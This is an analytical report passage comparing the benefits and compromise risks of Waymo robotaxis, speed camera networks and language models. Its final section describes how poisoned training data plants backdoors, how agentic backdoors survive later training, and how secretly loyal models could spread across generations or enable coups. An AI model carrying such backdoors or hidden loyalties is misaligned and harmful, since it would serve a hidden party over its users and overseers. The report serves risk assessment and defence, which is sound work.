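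The 95 percent reduction is based on about three serious crashes, the number implied by Waymo's published rates, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. A count of three is statistically compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be between 85 and 99 percent. Evidence from a single city can be even weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo drove 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, but human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

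An independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports on driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. This excluded trivial cases, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same regions. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes and no fatal ones.

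Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, though Waymo had only two reportable crashes there. The comparison also depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, about five times the 1.27 reported by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo corrected for unreported crashes and gave extra weight to the dense districts it serves, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method is probably fairer to a fleet that works downtown. Even against the lower human rate, Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco were 76 percent less frequent, though that result is based on only five crashes.

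Other studies help explain where the gain comes from. In a peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues split crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer data show the same pattern, with 12 intersection crashes that set off an airbag, against 241 expected. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 34 against 57 expected. Robotaxis seldom run into the car in front, but they can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting them from behind.

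Insurance claims are useful because they depend neither on police reports nor on how Waymo describes a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Third parties made nine property damage claims, 88 percent fewer than for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92 percent fewer. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so modern brakes and airbags explain little of the difference.

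### What the critics say

Analysts cited by Quartz object that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped, that catastrophic crashes are too rare to count reliably, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study partly answers the last objection, but it still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to publish it. The study also warns that its results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

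The objection about rare crashes is strongest for deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. One or two crashes more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

Another criticism is that many robotaxis have nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. In Jang's comparison, which used data from several operators, about 66 percent of crashes of human-driven cars injured someone, against 28 percent for driverless cars. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash hurts someone, not how often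 cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low", and the IIHS researchers agree that a car is not safe just because it beats an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. But that average is the right comparison for measuring the safety gain in routine driving, because those drivers are on the road too.

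A less obvious weakness is that the record averages over many software versions. Jang notes that every new release changes the risk an insurer covers. Waymo replies that researchers have always pooled versions when studying safety equipment such as automatic brakes. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the past gain, but it gives weaker evidence about next month's release. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion.

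### When the whole fleet fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). They blamed a "system failure" in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, though Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos in which other vehicles had hit stopped robotaxis from behind.

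In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gave a fuller explanation. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, after which each car followed a safety rule to stop where it was. This rule makes sense for a single malfunctioning car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars follow it at once on ring roads and overpasses. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

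Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that Beijing responded by suspending new permits for the whole industry nationwide. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that the government lifted the suspension in July. Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August, after four months away.

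Waymo had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights. Gioino writes that Waymo's local fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. The city's emergency director complained that police and rescue crews had to move the cars themselves.

A fleet-wide failure also overwhelms the staff who help the cars remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. One person for every 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times. If 1,000 cars needed help at once, each person would have about 14 cars to deal with.

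According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 for a fault that made them drive into roadworks on freeways, and an estimated 100 percent of them had the defect. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was going on. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the recall was Waymo's second in just over a month.

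Every Waymo car with freeway software had the same fault in reading rows of cones, whereas in a human fleet the company could retrain or dismiss the one driver who misread them. The fault couldn't have shown up in Waymo's favourable crash figures, because the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

None of these failures is known to have been caused by a compromise. They show how many cars one cause can affect at once, but not how often attacks will happen. They also did far less harm than a deliberate attack might, because the cars only stopped, whereas an attacker might make them hit people.

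### The break-even sum

Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days, or about 46 a year. The data to the end of June show 55 fewer such crashes in 271.3 million miles, which is a similar rate of about 42 a year for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week.

There is no real takeover from which to estimate the loss, so the sum has to use hypothetical ones. In the smaller, an attacker seriously injures or kills 400 people, about one for every ten cars in the June recall. In the larger, the toll is 4,000, or about one per car. The break-even formula also credits the AI system with the large-scale capture of people that it prevents, but nobody could bribe thousands of taxi drivers to crash on the same day, so that term is roughly zero. That leaves:

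45.6 / 400 = 11.4 percent a year

45.6 / 4,000 = 1.1 percent a year

If the smaller attack is the worst that could happen, the fleet does more good than harm as long as people expect a takeover less than once in nine years. For the larger attack, the limit is once in 88 years.

The sum depends on several assumptions:

- One avoided crash counts the same as one injured person. These are different units, because a crash can injure several people. Federal crash reports record only the worst injury in each crash, so Waymo can't count the injured.
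- A serious injury counts the same as a death.
- Waymo's human benchmark and its estimate of its own crash rate are both right.
- Every robotaxi mile replaces a mile that an average person would have driven.
- The only loss is the injuries from the attack itself. The sum leaves out ambulances stuck in traffic, and assumes that the service resumes at once.
- There is one kind of takeover, and its yearly chance does not rise as the fleet grows.

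The next table changes some of these assumptions, one at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even for 400 injuries | Break-even for 4,000 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is at the top of its statistical range | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| The human rate of serious crashes is half Waymo's benchmark | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| A third of robotaxi miles replace no human driving | 7.4% | 0.7% |
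| Each avoided crash would have seriously injured 1.2 people | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| The takeover ends the service for ten years | 5.3% | 1.0% |

The safety gain depends mostly on how many serious crashes human drivers would have had, because Waymo already avoids nearly all of them. Critics are right that three serious crashes are a very small sample, but this uncertainty hardly affects the result. An error in the estimate for human drivers would matter much more.

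The row about miles that replace no driving covers empty cars on their way to the next passenger, and trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or not at all. The last row reflects how the public reacts to accidents. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. If a takeover caused 400 injuries and led to a ten-year ban, the ban would do more harm than the attack, because the return to human driving would bring back about 456 serious crashes.

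The tenfold difference between the two hypothetical attacks matters more than any of these changes. People debating whether the fleet is worth the risk should therefore spend less time on Waymo's crash statistics and more on what an attacker could make the cars do.

Fleet size cancelled out in the hospital example, but it matters with cars because the safety gain grows more slowly than the fleet. Waymo notes that an average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles. While robotaxis are rare, each one that avoids a crash usually prevents the whole crash. If they replaced every car, two of them would often be avoiding the same crash, and the gain per car could fall by as much as 44 percent. There is no similar reason for the loss per car from a takeover to shrink.

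### How likely is a takeover?

Waymo's record is still too short to show that the risk of a fleet takeover is low. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Even if nobody has taken over the fleet since, six clean years rule out only yearly risks above 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 26 clean years to show that the yearly risk is below 11.4 percent, and more than 260 to show that it is below 1.1 percent. The 271.3 million miles driven do not shorten that time, because cars with the same software count as one system.

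Because there is no usable record, the best evidence is about which outside instructions the cars accept. Waymo says it has no remote drivers. When a car's software can't decide what to do, it requests advice from a member of staff, which it can reject. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as an exception, some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, though Waymo says they have never done so outside training. An attacker who controlled only this link could block many streets, but would struggle to injure hundreds of people at that speed.

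Other companies give their staff different powers. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven operators in February 2026, and his office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. According to the report, Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. They also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. That was one person's honest mistake, but someone who had broken into the assistance system could give the same wrong answer to every car that requested help.

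Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, offered the strongest assurance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told the senator that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can steer, brake or accelerate a truck remotely, though he described parts of the company's cybersecurity design as too sensitive to publish. The assurance holds only while the truck's software is genuine, because an attacker who could install a false update could also replace the code that rejects dangerous commands.

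The update system is therefore much more dangerous than the assistance link. In the June recall, Waymo will install new software on the cars itself because it owns all of them. This is an advantage over ordinary recalls, in which many owners never bring their cars in. But an intruder or a disloyal employee could use the same process to install malicious code, and the recalled cars can all drive on freeways, so an attacker would not be limited to city speeds. The public has almost no evidence about how well any operator protects this process.

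If the July explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is right, an attacker could stop a fleet just by cutting its connection to the cloud, without sending the cars anything. The Chinese portal reports that in June officials finished drafting a compulsory national standard under which a car must handle a lost connection safely by itself. This removes an easy attack but makes another harder to stop, because a car that can drive without a connection can keep going after the company tries to halt it. A sensible compromise would be for each car to pull over somewhere safe when it loses contact and stay there until someone has checked it.

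As with the hospital pumps, the size of the loss is easier to control than the chance of an attack. At the same pessimistic chance of 5 percent a year, the fleet is worth having if the worst takeover would seriously injure no more than 45.6/0.05, or 912 people, about one for every four recalled cars. Engineers might keep injuries below that limit with an emergency brake that has its own sensors and a program that no remote update can alter. They would have to test the brake against software programmed to hit people, since ordinary driving wouldn't show whether it could stop such an attack. But if the brake had a fault like the one in the roadworks recall, a mechanic would have to visit every car.

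## Speed cameras in place of traffic stops

A speed camera has far less authority than a driverless taxi. It can photograph a car and start a process that leads to a fine, but it can't touch the car or the driver. It also does a job that people often do unfairly, because a police officer who sees several cars speeding has to choose which one to stop.

Most speed cameras use a sensor to measure a car's speed and a fixed rule, rather than a learned AI model, to compare it with a threshold that officials have set. Some newer cameras also detect phone use, which no simple rule can do from a photograph. According to Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025*, cameras that the Dutch prosecution service introduced in 2025 caught more than 73,000 people using a phone on the road. But even the simplest camera network resembles a fleet of AI systems, because it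 applies one procedure to everybody and its units often share software and a network. Nobody suspects a speed threshold of strange reasoning or hidden motives, so cameras make it easier to see how narrow authority alone affects the size of a loss.

### Who gets a ticket and who gets stopped

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compares the race of drivers ticketed by cameras or stopped by police in Chicago with the race of those driving on each road. Earlier studies had often used the residents of the surrounding neighbourhood as the benchmark, although many drivers are only passing through. Xu and colleagues used phone-location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago area and estimated drivers' race from the census areas where they lived. They compared these estimates with 2019 police records of nearly 650,000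 traffic stops and more than 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras, according to *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (Dean, 2024).

On roads where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 percent of the camera tickets but made up about 70 percent of police stops. A Black driver on those roads was about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a camera ticket and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police. Where half of the drivers were white, white drivers made up less than 20 percent of stops.

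The camera figure is less certain than the police-stop figure. University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that officers record the race of the drivers they stop, but the researchers had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the census tract where the city mailed the ticket. An address can't show whether Black residents of a mixed neighbourhood get more tickets than their white neighbours. The benchmark is also everyone on the road rather than everyone breaking the law, so the comparison can't rule out that Black drivers commit more offences. But if the cameras measure speed correctly, 54 percent is a rough estimate of the Black share of speeders, well below the 70 percent for police stops.

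Chicago may not be typical. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops across neighbourhoods in ten American cities, after adjusting for how much and how fast people drove. In Mesa, police made more stops in areas with more non-white residents, while in Houston they made fewer. On average across the ten cities, police made more stops in these areas, but the result was barely statistically significant.

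### How many crashes the cameras prevent

The best evidence on safety comes from New York. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) examines the installation of about 2,000 cameras there between 2014 and 2023, using records of 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. The city installed the cameras in stages, which allowed a difference-in-differences design. This design compares the change at places with a new camera to the change over the same period at places without one. For example, if collisions fell from 100 to 80 near new cameras and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 15 fewer collisions.

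The cameras reduced collisions by an average of 5 percent a month and injuries by 2.5 percent. Over the first seven months, these reductions compound to 30 and 16 percent. Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) notes that the study covers one city, where cameras operate only in school zones, and counts only collisions reported to the police.

Other estimates are lower. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that research on the same city's cameras between 2019 and 2021 found a 14 percent fall in crashes. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* estimates an average reduction of up to 15 percent at camera sites. A city planning a new programme would be wise to assume a reduction closer to 15 percent than 30.

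None of these studies measures what happens when a city withdraws its traffic police and relies on cameras. A camera can't detect that a driver is drunk or get a dangerous driver off the road. Much of officers' roadside work also has little to do with speed. Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, writes that more than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment.

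### Why Black neighbourhoods still got the most tickets

Levinson, who worked on the Chicago study, calls cameras "equal opportunity ticketers". But ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found a large racial gap when it analysed millions of the city's speed and red-light camera tickets. From 2015 to 2019, households in majority-Black ZIP codes received about four tickets each, compared with more than three in majority-Hispanic ZIP codes and less than two in majority-white ones. Chicago had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, so their locations alone don't explain the gap.

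Road design explains much of the difference in ticket numbers between neighborhoods. One camera stands on a four-lane stretch of West 127th Street, beside a steel plant in a majority-Black area, and another on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area with crosswalks and a pedestrian island. Both roads have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles an hour over the limit, and the second issued five.

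The two findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the drivers on each road, while ProPublica compared them with the households in each ZIP code. Suppose 10,000 people drive past a camera on a wide road and 10,000 past one on a narrow road. Black drivers make up 80 percent of the traffic on the wide road and 20 percent on the narrow one. People are more likely to speed on the wide road, so the camera there issues 200 tickets and the other issues 20. If each camera tickets Black drivers in proportion to their share of its traffic, they get 160 tickets on the wide road and 4 on the narrow one. That is about 75 percent of the tickets, although Black drivers are only half of the drivers.

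Replacing officers with cameras can remove an officer's bias but not the effects of unequal streets. Levinson is right about how cameras treat individual drivers, but people who live near wide roads still pay more in fines. Those roads are also more dangerous for pedestrians, and ProPublica cites a city report that Black Chicagoans died in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents. The cameras may therefore bring those neighbourhoods both the most fines and the largest safety gains. Rebuilding the roads would reduce the need for fines.

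### Malware in Victoria

In June 2017 the WannaCry ransomware worm, which had already spread around the world, got into the network of fixed speed and red-light cameras in the Australian state of Victoria. The *Interim Report on Viral Infection* (2017), by the state's independent Road Safety Camera Commissioner, counted 110 infected computers. The commissioner's *Report to the Minister for Police on the Malware Infection* (2018) used system logs to reconstruct the spread. The worm infected all 102 camera systems with surviving logs within 48 hours, including 55 on one part of the network in just over 90 minutes.

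Having several suppliers gave only partial protection. Victoria had three, and two used Windows 7 computers that the worm could infect. The third used Linux, and its computers were not infected. The worm couldn't infect cameras with older versions of Windows, but repeated attacks from the infected machines crashed many of them. The Commissioner could find no reason for linking the camera sites to one another.

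The police withdrew fines before anyone knew whether the infection had affected them. They first cancelled 590, according to iTnews' *Vic Police cancels 590 road fines after WannaCry infection*. Days later, *Victorian traffic cameras infected with WannaCry* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) put the number at up to 8,000. 3AW, the radio station that broke the story, later reported more than 50,000 in *Fines from infected cameras set to stand*.

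The fines turned out to be sound because the worm had not reached the separate devices that measured speed. One supplier recalculated all its automatic speed readings and found a single rounding difference, in the motorist's favour. The worm also failed to encrypt any files. This was a mild test, since WannaCry spreads by itself and nobody had aimed it at the cameras. The Commissioner accepted that more malignant software could have prevented far more enforcement.

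Technicians had patched every infected machine by 22 June, 16 days after the first known infection. As a precaution, officials stopped testing and maintenance for about a month, so some cameras' certificates expired and the state had to switch those cameras off. The resulting backlog lasted until at least January 2018.

### An intrusion at the Dutch prosecution service

On 17 July 2025 the Dutch prosecution service disconnected its systems from the internet because of signs that someone had exploited flaws in its Citrix software. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service (2025) later confirmed unauthorised access to some of those systems but found no sign that anyone had changed or removed data. DutchNews.nl's *Speed cameras forced offline by prosecution service cyberattack* (2025) reports that the disconnection also took speed cameras offline, though a spokesman said nobody had hacked the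 cameras themselves. A local newspaper reported that "dozens" of cameras were offline, but the service confirmed only several.

The service worked under emergency procedures until 25 September, according to the Openbaar Ministerie's annual report, *Jaarbericht 2025*. That was ten weeks, though some cameras may have returned sooner. Speeding fines fell from 5.97 million in 2024 to 5.49 million in 2025, according to *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026), from the CJIB, the national fine-collection agency. The intrusion cannot be blamed for the whole fall, because Security Management reports that the justice ministry's explanation mentions the replacement of equipment. Even if the outage had caused all of it, the lost fines would total about €38 million, at an average of €79.99 each.

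The same shutdown was more dangerous for criminal record checks, because missing a warning about someone who looks after children matters much more than missing a speeding fine. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) told parliament in August that the national register of criminal records had received no new information from prosecutors since 17 July. Officials use that register to screen childcare workers, taxi drivers and adoptive parents, so they had to arrange for the police to supply data on the most serious violent and sexual offences directly.

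### Why the losses stayed small

If the worst a compromise can do is switch the cameras off, its cost is the safety they would have provided in the meantime. Call the yearly routine gain B and the length of the outage, in years, T. Leaving out the possible capture of human officers, the break-even formula becomes

B / (B × T) = 1 / T

The size of the gain cancels out. If each outage lasts ten weeks, or 0.19 years, the limit is about 5.2 outages a year, so the cameras would be worth having even if someone shut them down five times a year. If every camera in Victoria had been off from June 2017 until the following January, the limit would still be nearly two such outages a year.

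This calculation assumes that the roads become no more dangerous than they were before the cameras. They may become more dangerous if the country no longer has enough traffic police. In 2025 the Dutch authorities issued 92 percent of traffic fines by number plate, without stopping the driver, and officers could hardly have replaced those fines with traffic stops at short notice.

An attacker might also leave the cameras on and falsify their results. ThaiCERT's *Slovakia Warns of Cybersecurity Risks in Speed Cameras* reports that Slovakia's national security authority inspected speed cameras and found remote access already set up and software that did not match the declared version. The authority warned that attackers could delete evidence or insert false violations. This would be more serious than an outage, but its cost would still have a limit. If every Dutch speeding fine in 2025 had been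 false, the state would have owed drivers about €440 million, plus the cost of returning it.

Most of that loss would be reversible. Officials can suspend thousands of fines with one decision, check them at leisure, and refund or reinstate them. Because the records are held centrally, one error can affect everyone, but officials can also correct it for everyone. Police can't undo a fatal shooting at a traffic stop, such as a Minnesota officer's killing of Philando Castile in 2016.

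A wrong fine can be reversed only if somebody notices the problem and has reliable evidence to check. In Victoria, two independent devices must agree on a car's speed and two people must review the case separately before a fine goes out. An attacker who altered both readings before they reached the reviewers could defeat these checks and leave no accurate reading from which to recalculate the speed. Reporting was also poor. The department in charge learned of the infection in mid-June, but the police minister first heard about it from a journalist on 22 June. The Commissioner found that contractors feared penalties for admitting mistakes. The Newcastle Herald's *Vic cyber attack recommendations ignored* reports that urgent security improvements were still outstanding two years later.

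### What would make cameras more dangerous

Fines are harder to reverse for people who can't afford them. In Chicago, a $100 ticket can grow to $244 with late penalties. ProPublica describes Rodney Perry, a 28-year-old business owner whose unpaid tickets and penalties came to more than $700. The city clamped his car, and he had to borrow money to get it released. If the tickets had been false, a refund a year later would not have made up for the weeks he spent without a car or the second job he took to pay the fines. Cities could prevent much of this harm by freezing penalties as soon as they suspect a fault.

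Five of Perry's eight speeding tickets in 2021 were for driving 6 or 7 miles an hour over the limit, which had not led to a fine before that March. The city had expanded the programme mainly by lowering the threshold for a fine, without adding cameras. The city council approved the change, so the system had not been compromised. However, an intruder or a dishonest official who could alter the same setting could also affect every driver at once.

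The balance would change if cameras could trigger something worse than a bill. Suppose a city's cameras prevent 200 injuries a year and a ten-week outage would allow 38. If an attacker could also send armed officers after innocent drivers, and 400 people were hurt before the police caught on, the break-even probability of compromise would fall to 200/438, or 46 percent a year. If the cameras could stop cars remotely and an attack on busy motorways hurt 4,000 people, it would fall to 5 percent. These casualty figures are invented, but they show how adding one power can make an easy decision hard. Requiring a person to approve each arrest would help, provided that the person checks the evidence and doesn't simply trust the alert. Machines that can use force themselves would need a separate justification.

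Location tracking carries a different risk, because nobody can take back stolen records once a thief has copied them. The Commissioner examined 140,846 events from one highway on one day, checking each minute for number plates, to find out when Victoria's cameras had failed. A thief could use logs like these to learn where a judge or a journalist had driven. Operators could limit the damage by deleting records within a few days if the driver broke no rule.

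## Models with poisoned training data or hidden loyalties

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody can reliably read a hidden instruction from those numbers, so a buyer needs other evidence to judge whether someone has corrupted a model. Suppliers usually offer good test results, but these are almost no help in detecting corruption.

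### How a planted behaviour stays hidden

Suppose a few hundred training documents contain a rare code word followed by nonsense. A model that produces nonsense after the code word will predict those documents better, so training strengthens the link between the two. No other document contains the code word, so the rest of the training does little to weaken the link. The finished model writes normally until somebody uses the code word.

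If a bank then tests the corrupted model on 10,000 questions and none contains the code word, the model will score as well as a clean one. If one question did contain it, the wrong answer would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberately corrupted small models with clean ones. At the largest size, the corrupted models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests and the clean model 58.3 percent. High scores are still good evidence of the routine gain.

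### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to corrupt because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever it saw a chosen phrase.

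The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 percent, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. More clean data therefore gives much less protection than people had thought, and a larger collection gives an attacker more places to hide a document.

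The study does not show that 250 documents could make a leading company's model do serious harm. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is easy to notice, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. Companies train their models further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive realistic training of this kind. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a signal, and more training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They also got models to comply with harmful requests by planting examples in the later training data, where the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But that data usually comes from a company's own staff and contractors, so an outsider would struggle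 to plant examples in it.

The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that outsiders can feasibly get text into training data by posting it on public websites, and they offer a way to estimate how much of it survives collection and filtering. That survival rate matters as much to the probability of compromise as the figure of 250 documents.

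### Does later training remove it?

Hu and colleagues answered part of the question that the 2025 study left open. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, which was meant to make them run a command that would download and start an attacker's program whenever a prompt contained a certain signal. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. In 32 attempts at each test prompt containing the signal, the largest agents ran the command at least once on 92.7 percent of the prompts, the middle ones on 51.9 percent and the smallest on 13.1 percent. The agents almost never ran it without the signal.

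A success rate that rises with model size is worrying, though three small models are a weak basis for predicting results for one a hundred times larger. The attack also needed far more poisoned text than the gibberish attack did, roughly half a million documents, or 0.1 percent of the total. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with a different, less effective signal. Its success rate fell from 20 percent of prompts at the full amount to 1.4 percent at 2,500 documents, in a single training run. Even 1.4 percent could be useful to an attacker who can reach thousands of machines, but it would not give them reliable control.

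There is also evidence that later training can disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during one stage of training, then switched it off with a clean round of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In Hu and colleagues' largest agents, the same technique lowered the success rate only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. The two teams planted different behaviours at different stages, so both results may well be right. A buyer who knows only that a model has had safety training can't tell which result applies.

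### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, put the possible kinds of corruption on a scale, running from crude damage to a model that works for somebody else:

| Kind of corruption | What the model does | Banerjee and Aarne's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse or wastes computing power | Fairly easy to detect with performance tests; attackers have little reason to try it yet |
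| Ideological bias | Favours one political side across many topics | Easy to detect by asking repeatedly; hard to remove, and people disagree about what is neutral |
| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves when a signal appears | Feasible now; harder to detect because it can stay inactive during tests |
| Sophisticated secret loyalty | Works out for itself how to help its hidden master, without needing a signal | Beyond current models but possible in the near future; the most serious long-term threat |

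Many cases fall between the last two rows. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into openly available models. Those loyalties are narrow, and a model that favours one politician in a few kinds of conversation is much less dangerous than one that looks for opportunities to act on its loyalty everywhere. The worst case is a loyalty that spreads to other models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a chief executive who has AI workers make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation then does the same to its successor until loyal systems reach the armed forces.

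The IAPS report considers foreign states the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the skill and a history of sabotaging industrial equipment. It rates insiders as moderately likely, and singles out executives because they can often override security controls. It rates ordinary criminals as less likely, since ransomware pays better and takes less effort. A model used in defence or government is therefore at greater risk than the same model used to answer questions about parcel deliveries, even if both score the same on tests.

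### Has it already happened?

Banerjee and Aarne write that data poisoning is already happening. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards.

The IAPS report relies on a blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), whose evidence is thinner than the report implies. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, for more than 25 models. A prompt that mentioned him and his methods worked on R1 without an internet connection, so the post concludes that R1 must have learned from the collection during training. But nobody had inspected the training data. The post also doesn't report trying a similar prompt without Pliny's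 name, which might have worked just as well if R1's safeguards were weak. It gives no evidence that he published the collection to corrupt R1. The case makes it plausible that public text weakened a commercial model's safeguards, but it does not establish a deliberate backdoor.

A second case also involves R1. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of responses with severe flaws rose by almost half, to 27.2 percent. But gersonkroiz failed to reproduce the effect in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, and warns that the attempt itself may have been flawed. Even if the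 effect is real, it could be an accidental result of training a model to avoid certain subjects. Outsiders have studied R1 closely and still can't say whether anybody corrupted it, so the small number of known cases is poor evidence that corruption is rare.

### Banerjee's case for the defenders

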